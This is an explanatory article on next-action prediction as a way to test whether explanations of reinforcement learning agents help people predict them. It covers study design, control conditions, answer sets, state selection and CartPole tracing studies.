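# Next-action prediction as a test of explanations for reinforcement learning policies

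## What is next-action prediction, and what is it meant to measure?

Next-action prediction is a way of testing explanations of AI systems on people. A participant sees an agent in some situation, usually with an explanation of its behaviour, and predicts what it will do next. The test is common in explainable reinforcement learning, where researchers try to make trained agents understandable to the people who build, check or work beside them. They use it to measure whether an explanation has taught people anything about the agent. If people predict the agent's actions better with the explanation than without it, the explanation presumably helped.

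### Agents, policies and Q-values

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment and receives a number, called the reward, after each action. Over many attempts, it adjusts its behaviour to collect as much reward as it can in the long run.

*Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Gyevnar and Towers, 2025) uses a small grid world as its running example. Farmers grow crops there, skeletons try to kill everyone, and soldiers protect the farmers. The agent controls one soldier. The state describes the situation on which the agent's choice depends, here the positions of the soldier, the villager, the skeletons and the obstacles. The action space is the set of actions the agent can choose from: north, south, east, west and attack. The policy, written π, is the rule by which the agent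 chooses an action in each state, so π(s) is the action it takes in state s. In the paper's example scene, a skeleton threatens a villager and the soldier moves north to protect the villager.

Why north, when another skeleton stands closer? Many agents choose by comparing Q-values. The Q-value of an action is the agent's estimate of the total future reward from taking that action now and following its policy afterwards:

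Q(s, a) = expected value of R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Here R₁ is the reward for the coming action, R₂ the reward for the one after it, and so on. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. In an invented example, suppose γ is 0.9 and attacking the nearest skeleton earns 1 point at once but leaves the villager to die on the fourth step, which loses 10 points. The Q-value of attacking is then 1 − 0.9³ × 10, or about −6.3. Moving north earns nothing for three steps and 1 point on the fourth, so its Q-value is 0.9³ × 1, or about 0.7. An agent that takes the action with the highest Q-value goes north, whereas a spectator who thought only about the next reward would have guessed "attack".

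This calculation covers the next four actions. An agent's horizon, the number of actions over which it pursues its goal, is usually far longer. Gyevnar and Towers point out that agents commonly take hundreds or thousands of actions to reach a goal.

### Local and global explanations

An explanation can concern one decision or the policy as a whole. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022) uses both kinds. In one of its environments, where the difference is easy to see, the agent drives a car on a multi-lane motorway. At each step it can move a lane left, move a lane right, speed up, slow down or do nothing. It can earn rewards for changing lanes, speeding up and keeping to the right-most lane.

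A local explanation covers one decision in one state. Septon and colleagues used reward decomposition, in which the agent learns a separate Q-function for each kind of reward and adds them up to choose an action. A bar chart shows the viewer each reward's part of the Q-value for every action. In one screenshot, the lane-changing bar is the largest, so the viewer can tell that expected lane-changing rewards influence the agent most at that moment. The chart doesn't show what the car would do on an emptier road.

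A global explanation covers how the policy behaves across many states. Septon and colleagues used HIGHLIGHTS, which summarises the agent's behaviour in states where the choice of action matters. For the motorway, they ran the trained agent 2,000 times and scored each state by the gap between its best and worst Q-values, max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a). A state in which all five actions lead to much the same outcome scores low and is left out of the summary. People normally watch the high-scoring moments as short videos, which show what the agent does when a lot is at stake but don't, on their own, explain why.

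Next-action prediction concerns a single state, so it suits local explanations most directly. A global explanation can also help, but only if the viewer infers from the summary how the agent would act in a state that the summary may not include.

### The test, stated formally

Gyevnar and Towers ask whether, given a policy π, a state s and an explanation E of the policy for that state, a person can predict π(s) from a set of possible actions. In their grid world, the explanation might be pictures of the soldier's Q-values in various scenes. The participant then sees a scene and picks one of five actions, and "north" is correct if the soldier goes north. The options offered form the answer set, which can be smaller than the agent's action space. With five options, the chance level from random guessing is 20%.

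A prediction is correct if it matches what the agent actually does, even when that action is foolish. If the soldier had learned to wander away from villagers in danger, a participant who predicted a rescue would be wrong. This matters because people bring their own idea of good play to the task, and for a competent agent that idea will often give the right answer without the explanation.

The test can be extended to the next N actions. A participant then has to predict π(s) and the actions in the states that follow, which requires foreseeing how the environment will change. With the soldier's five moves, there are 5³ = 125 possible sequences of three, so the chance of guessing the whole sequence correctly is one in 125, compared with one in five for a single move. Gyevnar and Towers suggest another variant, in which people predict which action the agent rates worst.

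Next-action prediction can require rather different things of participants, as three studies illustrate. In *ReShap* (2026), 50 people looked at states from the video game Ms. Pac-Man together with a decision tree, a set of if-then rules, and worked out which action the tree would choose. They could find the answer by reading the rules, so a good score is evidence that the rules are legible. In *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026), people learned the policies of two robots and then predicted their actions in environments they had not seen before, so they had to retain something from the teaching. In *CausalXRL* (2026), people predicted more than a single move. One question about a strategy game had them choose among eight plans, such as building a barracks and then more ranged units. Following an explanation, learning from it and grasping a plan are all worth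 measuring, but a high score on one is weak evidence for the others.

### Why prediction should reveal understanding

The test is an indirect measure of the participant's mental model, the internal picture of how the agent works that a person uses to explain and predict what it does. According to *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018), initial instruction gives the user a first mental model of the system, and experience, including any explanations, refines it. A better model should then lead to better performance and more appropriate trust. Researchers can't observe the model directly, so they test predictions that depend on it. A person with an accurate picture of the soldier's priorities should be able to predict the move north.

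Hoffman and colleagues list eleven methods for drawing out mental models, including thinking aloud, sorting cards, drawing diagrams and finding the errors in a faulty explanation. In another, the prediction task, users see test cases, predict the results and explain their predictions. The task offers a "quick window into mental models", whereas a think-aloud session leaves the researcher with hours of transcript. Hoffman and colleagues say that each prediction should come with a confidence rating and a justification in the participant's own words, and that the researcher needs a clear rationale for the choice of cases. A study that records only the chosen action is quick to run but omits the participants' reasons, which are part of the method.

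Their scheme also uses prediction to measure how well the user performs. The same score is therefore both evidence about the user's mental model and a measure of the performance that the mental model is supposed to improve. Hoffman and colleagues treat the link between mental models and performance as a hypothesis that researchers should check, and they cite cases where it failed. In one study, people who drew more adequate diagrams of a system did not predict it better. In another, people controlled a simulated industrial process well although their understanding of it was limited or even wrong. Hoffman and colleagues therefore recommend using more than one method to probe mental models.

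A year earlier, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) had described the same idea as "forward simulation/prediction" in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*. People receive an explanation and an input and must predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. Doshi-Velez and Kim placed this among experiments where real people do simplified tasks. Such experiments cost less than watching doctors diagnose patients with a system's help, and they are open to lay people. But the paper left open how to design a simple task that keeps the essence of the real one, and the question applies to every prediction study since. For example, someone who can predict a soldier's next step may not be able to find the fault in its training.

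Researchers now often call the underlying property simulatability, meaning how well a person can reproduce a model's outputs, usually with the help of an explanation. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) had people and other language models predict a language model's answers, first without its explanation and then with it. They measured the explanation's usefulness by the difference in accuracy. Explanations helped both people and models. The average gain was roughly 0.31 for a weaker judging model and 0.15 for a stronger one, because the stronger model already predicted fairly well unaided. The size of the benefit therefore depends on both the explanation and the predictor.

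Researchers studying game-playing agents adopted the test with little change. *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems* (Koujalgi, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) takes the prediction task from Hoffman and colleagues' list and describes its use as widespread. It also gives the task a slightly different purpose, because it treats predictability as a requirement for the software itself. On that view, a low score may indicate an erratic agent as much as a poor explanation.

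### Why researchers do not simply ask

Many researchers ask people whether an explanation helped, which is easier than testing their predictions. Hoffman and colleagues provide a questionnaire in which people rate statements about whether an explanation is satisfying, complete or useful to their goals. It measures explanation satisfaction, defined as the degree to which users feel that they understand the system. Early evidence that the scale distinguishes good explanations from bad ones was thin. Eight volunteers gave good explanations an average of 42.75 points and deliberately bad ones 30.00, a large but only marginally significant difference.

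Gyevnar and Towers argue that explainable reinforcement learning relies too heavily on such ratings. They say researchers in the field seldom test explanations on people, and those who do tend to collect opinions. Answers can change with the wording of a question or the make-up of the sample, which makes results hard to reproduce. Above all, a researcher may call an explanation successful because people liked it, without testing it on its intended audience or task. Gyevnar and Towers want studies to measure "actionability", an explanation's ability to affect or change what people do. They propose next-action prediction as one of several objective measures, alongside tasks such as naming the agent's goal. They consider it easy to verify in any environment, but less informative over long horizons.

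Experiments outside reinforcement learning support the complaint. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) had 189 people learn to choose the best age at which to claim US Social Security benefits, with a calculator supplying the correct answers. One group practised without explanations, another received "placebic" explanations that contained no new information, and a third received explanations with real content. All then took a test without help. The group with real explanations earned higher accuracy bonuses than either of the others. Its errors were significantly smaller than the placebic group's, but not significantly smaller than those of the group without explanations. Yet people found the placebic explanations just as satisfying as the real ones. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), informative explanations also led to better scores, but there were no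 significant differences in the survey answers.

Comparable evidence from an actual reinforcement learning agent shows that a feeling of understanding can be a poor guide to what a person can do with an explanation. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) asked 100 people to work out which of four goals a Ms. Pac-Man agent was pursuing, so the chance level was 25%. Participants were right 53.0% of the time with a video of the agent in a similar situation and 28.7% of the time with a sentence stating the agent's next action. Yet they rated their understanding of the two explanations almost identically, at 3.56 and 3.50 on a five-point scale. The study also tested saliency maps, which *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes as heat maps over the pixels that matter most for the agent's decision.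 People felt they understood a saliency map better than a forecast of the agent's rewards, but they identified the goal less often with it (22.5% against 34.9%). Because the task was goal identification, these figures do not show how ratings would relate to next-action scores.

Hoffman and colleagues note that people overestimate how well they understand complex systems. An objective test can correct this. Shymanski and colleagues cite work by Chromik and colleagues in which users rated their own understanding lower after taking a test of their mental models.

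Self-reports are still useful. Gyevnar and Towers recommend collecting them alongside objective measures, because they record which explanations people prefer and may be relevant to whether people will adopt a system. Hoffman and colleagues recommend measuring trust repeatedly during a study, to track how it rises and falls as the user sees the system succeed and make errors. Ratings are also the only way to learn whether people's confidence matches their ability. In the Ms. Pac-Man study, people who saw the videos were generally more accurate when they felt more confident. But those who read the sentence about the next action were right in only 20.8% of the 48 answers they marked "very confident", which is below chance. Gyevnar and Towers warn that someone with strong false beliefs about an agent can be worse off than someone who never saw an explanation. Researchers need both a prediction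 and a confidence rating to identify such people.

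## How is a prediction study set up?

Two prediction studies can report the same accuracy but test different abilities. The score depends on what participants could consult when they answered, which states they saw, which answers they could choose from, and whom the researchers compared them with.

### Three basic designs

In a tracing study, the explanation is a readable version of the policy that participants can see while they work out the answer. In *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (Silva et al., 2019), for example, participants traced five states through policies for balancing a pole on a moving cart. With a decision tree, the participant starts at the top, checks each condition against the state and reads the action at the bottom. They don't need to remember anything or understand the agent's aims. Any errors are reading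 errors, and when there are few, the time participants take may be more informative than their score. As in the *ReShap* study, a good score shows that people can read the policy.

The diagram that readers trace is often a surrogate for the agent's policy, a simpler model that researchers fit to the agent's behaviour and that doesn't always choose the same action. In the computer tests for *CausalXRL*, decision trees predicted 94.1% of a trained agent's actions in the pole-balancing task but only 80.3% in a small strategy game. Someone who traced the strategy-game tree without a mistake would therefore still mispredict the agent about one time in five. The researcher has to decide whether to count the tree's action or the agent's as the correct answer.

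In a learn-then-predict study, participants work through examples with explanations, then predict the agent's next action in new cases without explanations. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2019) used this design for the strategy game StarCraft II, and *RACCER* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2023) used it for a small grid world. This design measures generalisation, because participants have to apply what they learned from the examples to new cases.

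*Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) applied the design to programs that classify film reviews and people's incomes. Participants studied 16 examples and then predicted the program's output for 16 or 32 new ones. Hase and Bansal kept the examples separate from the test cases because many explanations reveal the output of the case they explain. They also stopped participants from looking back at the examples, and some people found it hard to remember what they had learned. A low score in this design may therefore mean that the explanations were useless or that people had forgotten them.

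In a predict-then-see study, the researchers pause the agent at a series of decision points. At each one, the participant predicts the agent's next action, then sees what the agent did and an explanation for it. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) used this design with 14 decision points in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*. Because each explanation comes after the prediction, it can help only with later predictions, so the design measures learning over time.

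Learning during the study is hard to see in the raw scores. If accuracy drops at the tenth decision point, people may have learned nothing, or the tenth question may be hard. Researchers can vary the order of the questions between participants, or compare groups that answered the same question at the same stage. Participants who get no explanations can also learn, because they see the true action after each prediction.

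Some studies fall between these designs. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, showed 29 people how an agent moved on a simulated rescue mission. They predicted its next action, read an explanation in ordinary prose and predicted again. Participants had to work out from the agent's reasons what it would do, though they didn't have to remember the explanation for long.

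### Choosing the test states

The states shown to participants can be sampled at random from those the agent visits. Such a sample represents the agent's usual behaviour, which can be monotonous. Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023) point out in *GANterfactual-RL* that agents tend to use some actions much more than others and often repeat a few good routes. If the soldier in the grid world moves north in 70% of the sampled states, a participant who answers "north" every time scores 70%, although the chance level with five options is 20%.

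Researchers can instead select states where the choice of action matters most. Huber and colleagues let each of their Ms. Pac-Man agents play 50 more games, then used a version of the HIGHLIGHTS algorithm to select such states. Their participants had to name the objects that mattered most to the agent, not its next action, but the reasoning applies equally to prediction. Using an algorithm avoids the risk that researchers will hand-pick states that favour their own method, but the resulting test can still be lopsided. Gajcin and Dusparic found that HIGHLIGHTS selected mostly states in which the agent should shoot, so they altered it to obtain more variety.

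In a learn-then-predict study, the researcher also decides how much the test states should differ from the examples. Madumal and colleagues asked eight questions. Four were familiar, with the same chain of causes as in the examples but different values. The other four were novel and required participants to combine chains. If people do well only on the familiar questions, they have learned to recognise situations but can't extend what they know.

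The choice of states can determine whether an explanation appears to help. Zhang and colleagues showed this using GPT-4, a language model, as the predictor. Some of their rescue agents cleared rubble and saved victims as soon as they could, while others explored every room first. In some states, both kinds of agent make the same move but act differently afterward. The researchers took 20 such states for each kind and had GPT-4 predict what the agent would do next.

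For the agents that put rescue first, GPT-4 was right 85% of the time with the new explanations and 80% of the time with explanations written without information about the agent's policy. For the agents that explored first, the figures were 90% and 30%. GPT-4 predicted rescue by default, so a test using only the agents that put rescue first would have found hardly any benefit from the new explanations.

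Hase and Bansal guarded against a similar problem by including equal numbers of right and wrong outputs for each class, so that a participant who knew every true answer but nothing about the program would score only 50%. The equivalent for a game-playing agent is to include states where it does something a sensible player would not. Clear instructions help too. Hong and Roth told their participants to predict the "robot's" answer rather than give their own.

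Hong and Roth also found that easy questions hide the value of an explanation. When they added background facts to make questions clearer, their stronger judging model was right 62.7% of the time before it saw an explanation, which left little room for improvement. In the extreme case, almost everyone is right without help, so an explanation can hardly improve the score. This is called a ceiling effect. Questions that almost everyone gets wrong produce the opposite, a floor effect.

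### Building the answer set

A person who guesses at random on n questions with k options each will get n/k right on average. The table shows this average for a test of eight questions. The 36 options might be the squares of a six-by-six board.

| Options per question | Chance level | Average right out of 8 by guessing | Probability of 6 or more right by guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 4 | 14.5% |
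| 4 | 25% | 2 | 0.4% |
| 36 | 2.8% | 0.22 | about 1 in 80 million |

Two right answers out of eight is thus half the guessing average with two options, equal to it with four, and nine times it with 36. Some guessers will also score well above the average by luck. With two options, about one guesser in seven will get at least six questions right, so in a group of 30 guessers, about four will seem to understand the agent well. With 36 options, such lucky scores are extremely rare, but four guessers in five will get nothing right, and people with a partial understanding may not do much better.

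When an agent has a continuous or very large action space, Gyevnar and Towers suggest showing participants a subset of the actions. The chance level n/k is then valid only if every option looks plausible to someone who doesn't know the agent. For example, if the soldier's options were "north", two moves into rocks and two into water, n/k would be 20%, but anyone who knew that rocks and water are impassable would choose "north".

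Some researchers simplify the agent instead. Huber and colleagues removed four of Ms. Pac-Man's actions, such as "up and right", leaving five, because the effects of those four vary with the situation and are hard to convey to participants. Others ask about larger units of behaviour. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), a study of agents working in teams, had people predict whether a task would happen and which tasks could come next. A correct answer shows that a person understands some of the plan, but not whether they understand the individual moves.

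A "none of the above" option makes it harder to find the answer by elimination. In the driving study from *Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021), participants watched an eight-second video of a simulated car and predicted its next set of actions from five options, one of which was "none of the above."

An "I don't know" option is never the correct answer. It reduces guessing, but its effect depends on the points it earns. Madumal and colleagues gave two points for a correct prediction, one for "I don't know" and none for an error. Under that rule, guessing raises a person's average score only if they are more than 50% sure. Someone who is 40% sure of one action out of four can predict better than chance but scores higher on average by choosing "I don't know", and a person who chooses it for all eight questions gets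 half marks.

Hase and Bansal required people to answer every question because they were concerned that optional answers would favour explanations that apply to very few cases. A rule such as "the soldier attacks any skeleton next to it" might let people answer two questions out of eight with perfect accuracy and skip the rest. If people have to answer all eight, the score also reflects the six that the rule doesn't cover.

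### Assigning people to conditions

In a between-subject study, each participant sees only one kind of explanation, or none. Seeing one kind therefore can't affect how a participant responds to another, but the study needs many people and the groups may differ by chance. Huber and colleagues calculated that they needed 28 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of the size they expected, and recruited 30. Among the participants whose answers they analysed, women made up 40% of the group without explanations and 26% of the group that saw the new method. The latter group also had the most favourable attitude to AI.

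In a within-subject study, each participant experiences several conditions, so differences between people don't distort the comparison. The order of the conditions can still affect the results, because participants may improve with practice or get worse with fatigue. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* therefore counterbalanced the order, with some participants seeing the new explanations first and others the baseline ones. Participants in *CausalXRL* also experienced both conditions, with different questions in each.

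Another option is to ask the same questions before and after the explanation, as Hase and Bansal and the driving study did, so that the questions are equally hard in both rounds. Hase and Bansal attribute any improvement to the explanations alone, which goes a little too far, because their participants also saw the 16 examples a second time and had a second attempt at each question. Either could help, and a group that repeated both rounds without explanations would show how much. Zhang and colleagues partly avoided this problem by comparing several kinds of explanation. Everyone had a second attempt, so it can't account for differences between the kinds.

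### The control condition

The most important comparison is with people who see the agent's behaviour but no explanation. Without this control condition, a researcher can only compare scores with chance, and people usually do better than chance even without explanations. In Hase and Bansal's learn-then-predict test, random guessing would have been right 50% of the time, and participants who had studied examples without explanations were right about 69.7% of the time. When the researchers added explanations of five kinds, the average change in accuracy ranged from a loss of 2.6 percentage points to a gain of 5.7, and none of the changes was statistically significant. If they had not tested people without explanations, they might have credited the explanations with the whole difference between about 70% accuracy and the 50% expected by chance.

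Comparing two explanation methods can't replace a control group that sees no explanation. Gajcin and Dusparic compared two methods without such a group, so their study could show which method was better but not whether either one helped. Huber and colleagues had a control group, so they could test their suspicion that an older method would mislead people and leave them worse off than no explanation. People who saw the older method's explanations scored higher on average than the control group, with 1.18 points out of 3 against 0.8, and people who saw the new method's explanations averaged 1.65.

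What the control group receives in place of the explanation also matters. In *CausalXRL*, people in the control condition could browse earlier states and see SHAP values, which estimate how much each feature contributed to a decision. People given causal explanations could not browse earlier states. They answered eight of eight questions correctly, compared with four of eight in the control condition. The study compared two sets of aids using very few answers, and it does not show how people would have done with neither.

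Gyevnar and Towers recommend a "No Explanation" condition in every study, to check whether people's answers are close to random or biased in certain cases. They add that this condition could sometimes be a plain description of the agent's next action, such as "the soldier will move north", with no reason given. If people who also learn the reason do no better than those who see only the description, the reason has not helped them.

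This control works only when the question concerns a different state, a later action or the agent's goal, because the description already states what the soldier will do now. In the goal-identification study by Towers and colleagues, people who read such descriptions took longer over correct answers than over wrong ones, perhaps because they had to imagine how the move would serve each possible goal to find the right one. Hase and Bansal's unexplained examples served a similar purpose in a prediction test, since they showed the program's outputs without reasons and the questions concerned new cases.

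### Practice, exclusions and recruitment

A participant who doesn't know the rules of the game will predict badly however good the explanation is, so most researchers begin with a tutorial and a test. Huber and colleagues had people play Ms. Pac-Man and answer every question in a quiz correctly before they could continue. Participants in *CausalXRL* had three attempts at a quiz on the game and on causality, and all passed on their first attempt. Towers and colleagues removed anyone who got both introductory questions wrong, and added a comprehension question before each type of explanation. These checks make it more likely that a low score reflects a poor understanding of the agent rather than of the game, but they also limit the results to people who can pass them.

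Online studies exclude many participants for inattention. Gajcin and Dusparic recruited 153 people and kept the 121 who passed their attention checks. Madumal and colleagues excluded people who spent only a few seconds on the task or justified their predictions with gibberish. Bonuses for correct answers give participants a reason to try, and Huber and colleagues paid 10 cents a point.

Exclusion rules can bias a comparison if they affect one group more than another. Huber and colleagues excluded people who never looked at the explanations, a rule that could not apply to the control group. They also excluded people who gave nonsensical answers or finished unusually fast. They kept all 30 people in the control group but only 23 of the 30 assigned to see the new method's explanations. Those 23 may have been more diligent, which could partly explain their higher score. The researchers had publicly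 registered the study in advance, which makes it harder to change the plan to suit the results but doesn't remove this kind of imbalance.

Finally, researchers must choose the participants. Crowd workers are quick to recruit in large numbers, and students can attend a supervised session. Researchers disagree about what participants should already know. Anderson and colleagues excluded computer science students and anyone who had taken an AI course, because they wanted to learn how explanations affect non-experts. Hase and Bansal required at least one course in computer science or statistics, because their explanations involved probabilities. *CausalXRL* used eight strategy-game players, each with more than seven years' experience. Experts can judge whether an explanation makes strategic sense, but they may also predict a competent agent well without it. Eight people are also too few for firm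 statistical conclusions.

Bekkemoen and Langseth (2023), in *Supplementary Materials for “ASAP”*, which accompanies a method for summarising policies, say that evaluations differ so much between papers that they are hard to replicate or compare, and that researchers often ignore good practice from the study of human-computer interaction. They also object that cost leads researchers to recruit crowd workers and university students, who are not necessarily the people the explanations are for. An explanation that helps a student predict Ms. Pac-Man may do little to help an engineer find out why a robot keeps stopping.

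## What did the CartPole studies ask, and what did they find?

CartPole is a standard beginner's problem in reinforcement learning. A cart slides along a line with a pole balanced on top, and the agent has to keep the pole from falling. The state consists of four numbers: the cart's position, the cart's velocity, the pole's angle and how fast the pole is turning. At each step the agent pushes the cart left or right. It earns one point for every step in which the pole stays up and the cart remains on the screen. In the common version an attempt ends after 500 steps, so 500 is a perfect score.

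A very small policy can solve this problem, small enough to print on a page. Researchers have therefore used CartPole mainly for tracing studies.

### Working through a policy by hand

Vos and Verwer (2024), in *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, found that a decision tree with only four leaves, or end points, can balance the pole almost perfectly. When the pole leans right but is turning back to the left, the tree's action is to push the cart right, which speeds up the pole's turn and helps bring it upright. When the pole leans right and is also turning right, the action is again to push right, this time to catch the pole before it falls. The actions are mirrored when the pole leans left. The policy is therefore close to a single rule of pushing towards the side on which the pole leans.

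*Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (Bastani, Kim and Bastani, 2017) gave 46 graduate students with a background in machine learning two readable approximations of a CartPole controller. One was a decision tree with 15 nodes. The other was a decision set, a list of rules in which the first rule that fits determines the action. In one question, the students had to trace which action the decision set takes for a cart at position 0.3, moving at a velocity of 0.5, with its pole at an angle of 0.2.

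| Rule, in order | Value in this state | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pole angle between 0.29 and 0.86: left | 0.2 | Does not fit |
| Cart velocity between −1.29 and −0.43: left | 0.5 | Does not fit |
| Cart velocity between 0.43 and 1.29: left | 0.5 | Fits, so the action is left |
| Cart position between −0.34 and 0.34: right | 0.3 | Not reached |
| Otherwise: left | | Not reached |

A student who overlooked the third rule would have reached the fourth and answered "right". Intuition about balancing would not have helped much, since the rules give "left" when the cart is moving fast in either direction. According to the instructions, the answers depended only on the structure of the model, and participants didn't need to understand the cart and pole.

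The other two questions were about the policy as a whole. One was whether its action was independent of the cart's position, as it should be in theory, and the other was whether it treated left and right alike. The correct answer to both was no. Bastani and colleagues suggest that the policy had picked up these biases because its training runs always began from similar positions, usually with the pole falling to the left. It might therefore do badly from a different start. Someone could correctly trace the policy's action in any number of single states without noticing these biases.

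The students did at least as well with the tree as with the decision set, but the difference was not statistically significant. Bastani and colleagues report only the average accuracy over the three questions and that a majority of students answered each one correctly. A majority is weak evidence, because each question had two possible answers besides "skip", and 24 correct answers out of 46 would be enough. They checked that the correct answers for both approximations were also correct for the original controller, so the students were not learning something false about it.

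### Fifteen people, three decision aids

In the better-known CartPole study, *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, Silva and colleagues introduced a way to train decision trees with the gradient methods normally used for neural networks. During training, each branch blends its two outcomes instead of choosing one. The researchers then converted the result into an ordinary tree by keeping only the most heavily weighted variable at each branch and a single action at each leaf. They did the same for a decision list, a tree in which every condition either gives an action or leads to the next condition.

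Fifteen people filled in an online questionnaire. Each received the tree, the list and a simplified neural network. They used each aid to predict what the agent would have done in five CartPole states. They then rated statements such as "The model's logic is easy to follow" on a scale from 1 (very strongly disagree) to 7 (very strongly agree). The researchers also timed them.

The type of aid had a clear effect on the ratings (F(2,28) = 19.12, p < 0.0001). F is the ratio of the variation between the aids to the variation that the aids don't explain, and the low p-value means that differences this large would be very unlikely if the aids were equally good. In follow-up tests, both the tree (t = 6.02) and the list (t = 4.24) scored significantly higher than the network.

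Silva and colleagues compared completion times using Friedman's test, which ranks the three aids from fastest to slowest for each person and measures how closely the rankings agree. The agreement was strong (Q(2) = 26, p < 0.0001). With 15 people and three aids, Q has a maximum of 30, which it reaches when everyone's ranking is the same. People were significantly faster with the tree (z = −4.07) and with the list (z = −5.23) than with the network. Silva and colleagues report no test of the tree against the list.

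They also don't report how many predictions were correct, in either the paper or its appendix, even though predicting was the task and the study must have produced 75 predictions for each aid. Without the accuracy figures, the times are hard to interpret, because a participant who gives up and guesses also finishes quickly. The study shows that people found the tree and the list easier to use than the network and got through the questions faster with them, but not whether they predicted the agent better.

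Silva and colleagues also simplified the trained network before testing participants on it. Working out the trained network's action by hand means multiplying the state variables by many decimal weights, so the researchers binarised the weights, reducing each to one of two values, to make the calculation "much easier and less frustrating". After the questionnaire they showed participants the full network, and participants consistently said they would have abandoned the task if they had been given that version. The study may therefore understate how much harder a real network is to trace.

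The tree and the list were working policies, with average scores of 499.5 and 414.4 out of 500. The full network scored 500, but Silva and colleagues give no score for the simplified, binarised version, which may not have balanced a pole at all. For that aid, the correct answer to "what the agent would have done" was the result of a sum, not necessarily an action that a working policy would take.

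Neither this study nor the one by Bastani and colleagues had a control condition, and people might do rather well on CartPole without an explanation. Anyone who has balanced a broom on one hand knows to move the hand the way the broom is falling, which is nearly the same rule as Vos and Verwer's tree.

### When a program makes the predictions

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* also contains a CartPole test, but in this one a program predicts the agent's actions. Madumal and colleagues wanted to explain agents with a causal model, a diagram of which variables affect which others, with an action attached to each arrow. They specified the diagram by hand, then used the agent's stored experience to learn an equation for each effect, such as the change in the cart's velocity after a push to the left.

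Their Algorithm 1 uses these equations to predict the next action:

1. Put the current state into every equation, to predict the value that each variable would have one step later.
2. Calculate the absolute difference between each predicted value and the variable's current value.
3. Find the equation with the largest difference, and predict the action attached to it.

In an invented example, the cart's velocity is 0.10. The equation for "left" predicts −0.12 and the equation for "right" predicts 0.28. These differ from 0.10 by 0.22 and 0.18, so the algorithm predicts "left", the action with the larger difference.

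Madumal and colleagues reason that the agent tries to follow the best policy and will therefore take the action with the biggest corrective effect, though they acknowledge that this is an approximation. The algorithm uses only the size of a change, so it treats a push that tips the pole further over the same as one that straightens it by the same amount. It doesn't use the agent's Q-values or policy.

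The researchers tried three ways of learning the equations (linear regression, decision trees and small neural networks) in six environments, and measured accuracy over 100 episodes after training.

| Environment | State variables | Actions | Chance level | Linear regression | Decision tree | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 4 | 2 | 50% | 83.8% | 81.6% | 86.0% |
| MountainCar (drive a weak car up a hill) | 3 | 3 | 33.3% | 69.7% | 57.8% | 69.6% |
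| Taxi (collect and deliver passengers) | 4 | 6 | 16.7% | 68.2% | 74.2% | 67.9% |
| LunarLander (land a spacecraft) | 8 | 4 | 25% | 68.4% | 63.7% | 72.1% |
| BipedalWalker (make a robot walk) | 14 | 4, continuous | Not defined | 56.9% | 56.4% | 56.7% |
| StarCraft II, simplified | 9 | 4 | 25% | 94.7% | 91.8% | 91.4% |

For CartPole, 50% is a reasonable baseline, because an agent that pushed one way much more often than the other would soon run off the screen. The best accuracy was 86.0%, which means 72% fewer errors than guessing. Taxi's best accuracy was lower, at 74.2%, but because Taxi has six actions, that is still 69% fewer errors than guessing. The method did worst on BipedalWalker, whose continuous actions it can't handle accurately. It did best on StarCraft II, which has more variables than CartPole. Madumal and colleagues attribute this to the game's clear causal structure.

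The decision trees in *CausalXRL* were more accurate than these figures, although they were predicting a different agent. A tree fitted to the agent's choices has an advantage over equations that describe only the effects of actions. Algorithm 1 does notably well without information about those choices.

Madumal and colleagues treat the test as a minimum requirement, reasoning that if a model can't predict the agent, explanations drawn from it will be of no use to a person. Passing the test shows that the equations capture enough of the environment to identify the agent's action most of the time. It doesn't show whether the explanations help people, because the program evaluates every equation exactly, whereas a person would see a short explanation based on a few of them and would have to understand, remember and apply it. The paper's human participants saw only StarCraft II, so there are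 no human results to compare with the CartPole figures.

Other researchers have also used programs instead of people. *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025) compares types of policy by computed proxies for simulatability. In *Mental Modeling of Reinforcement Learning Agents by Language Models* (2024), language models used an agent's recent history to predict its actions in MountainCar, and did better than chance. The researchers suspect that common-sense knowledge of cars and hills helped. If so, part of the score reflects what the predictor already knew. People's experience with brooms creates the same problem.

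### What CartPole makes easy

More recent work with people has used CartPole for other purposes. In *Actionable AI* (Boulard, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2025), 22 pairs of non-experts steered a CartPole agent through gates, as in a ski slalom. One player could see the gates, and the other controlled two circles that attracted the cart. Nobody explained the agent or the circles to them. After half an hour, 14 pairs had reached a good level. Of the 22 people who knew beforehand that an AI controlled the cart, 15 said they had forgotten it while playing. The players had learned to get results from the agent, but the study did not test whether they could predict its next action.

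Tracing studies have moved to richer games. *ReShap* recorded response time and trust as well as accuracy in its Ms. Pac-Man study. The study tested only one kind of explanation, so it can't show whether another would have worked better.

CartPole is a convenient place to start, but several of its features make prediction unusually easy. With two actions and five states, someone guessing at random has a 19% chance of getting at least four right. Errors also don't show what a person misunderstood, because each state has only one possible wrong answer. One of Gyevnar and Towers' suggestions, asking which action the agent rates worst, adds nothing here because it is always the action the agent didn't choose.

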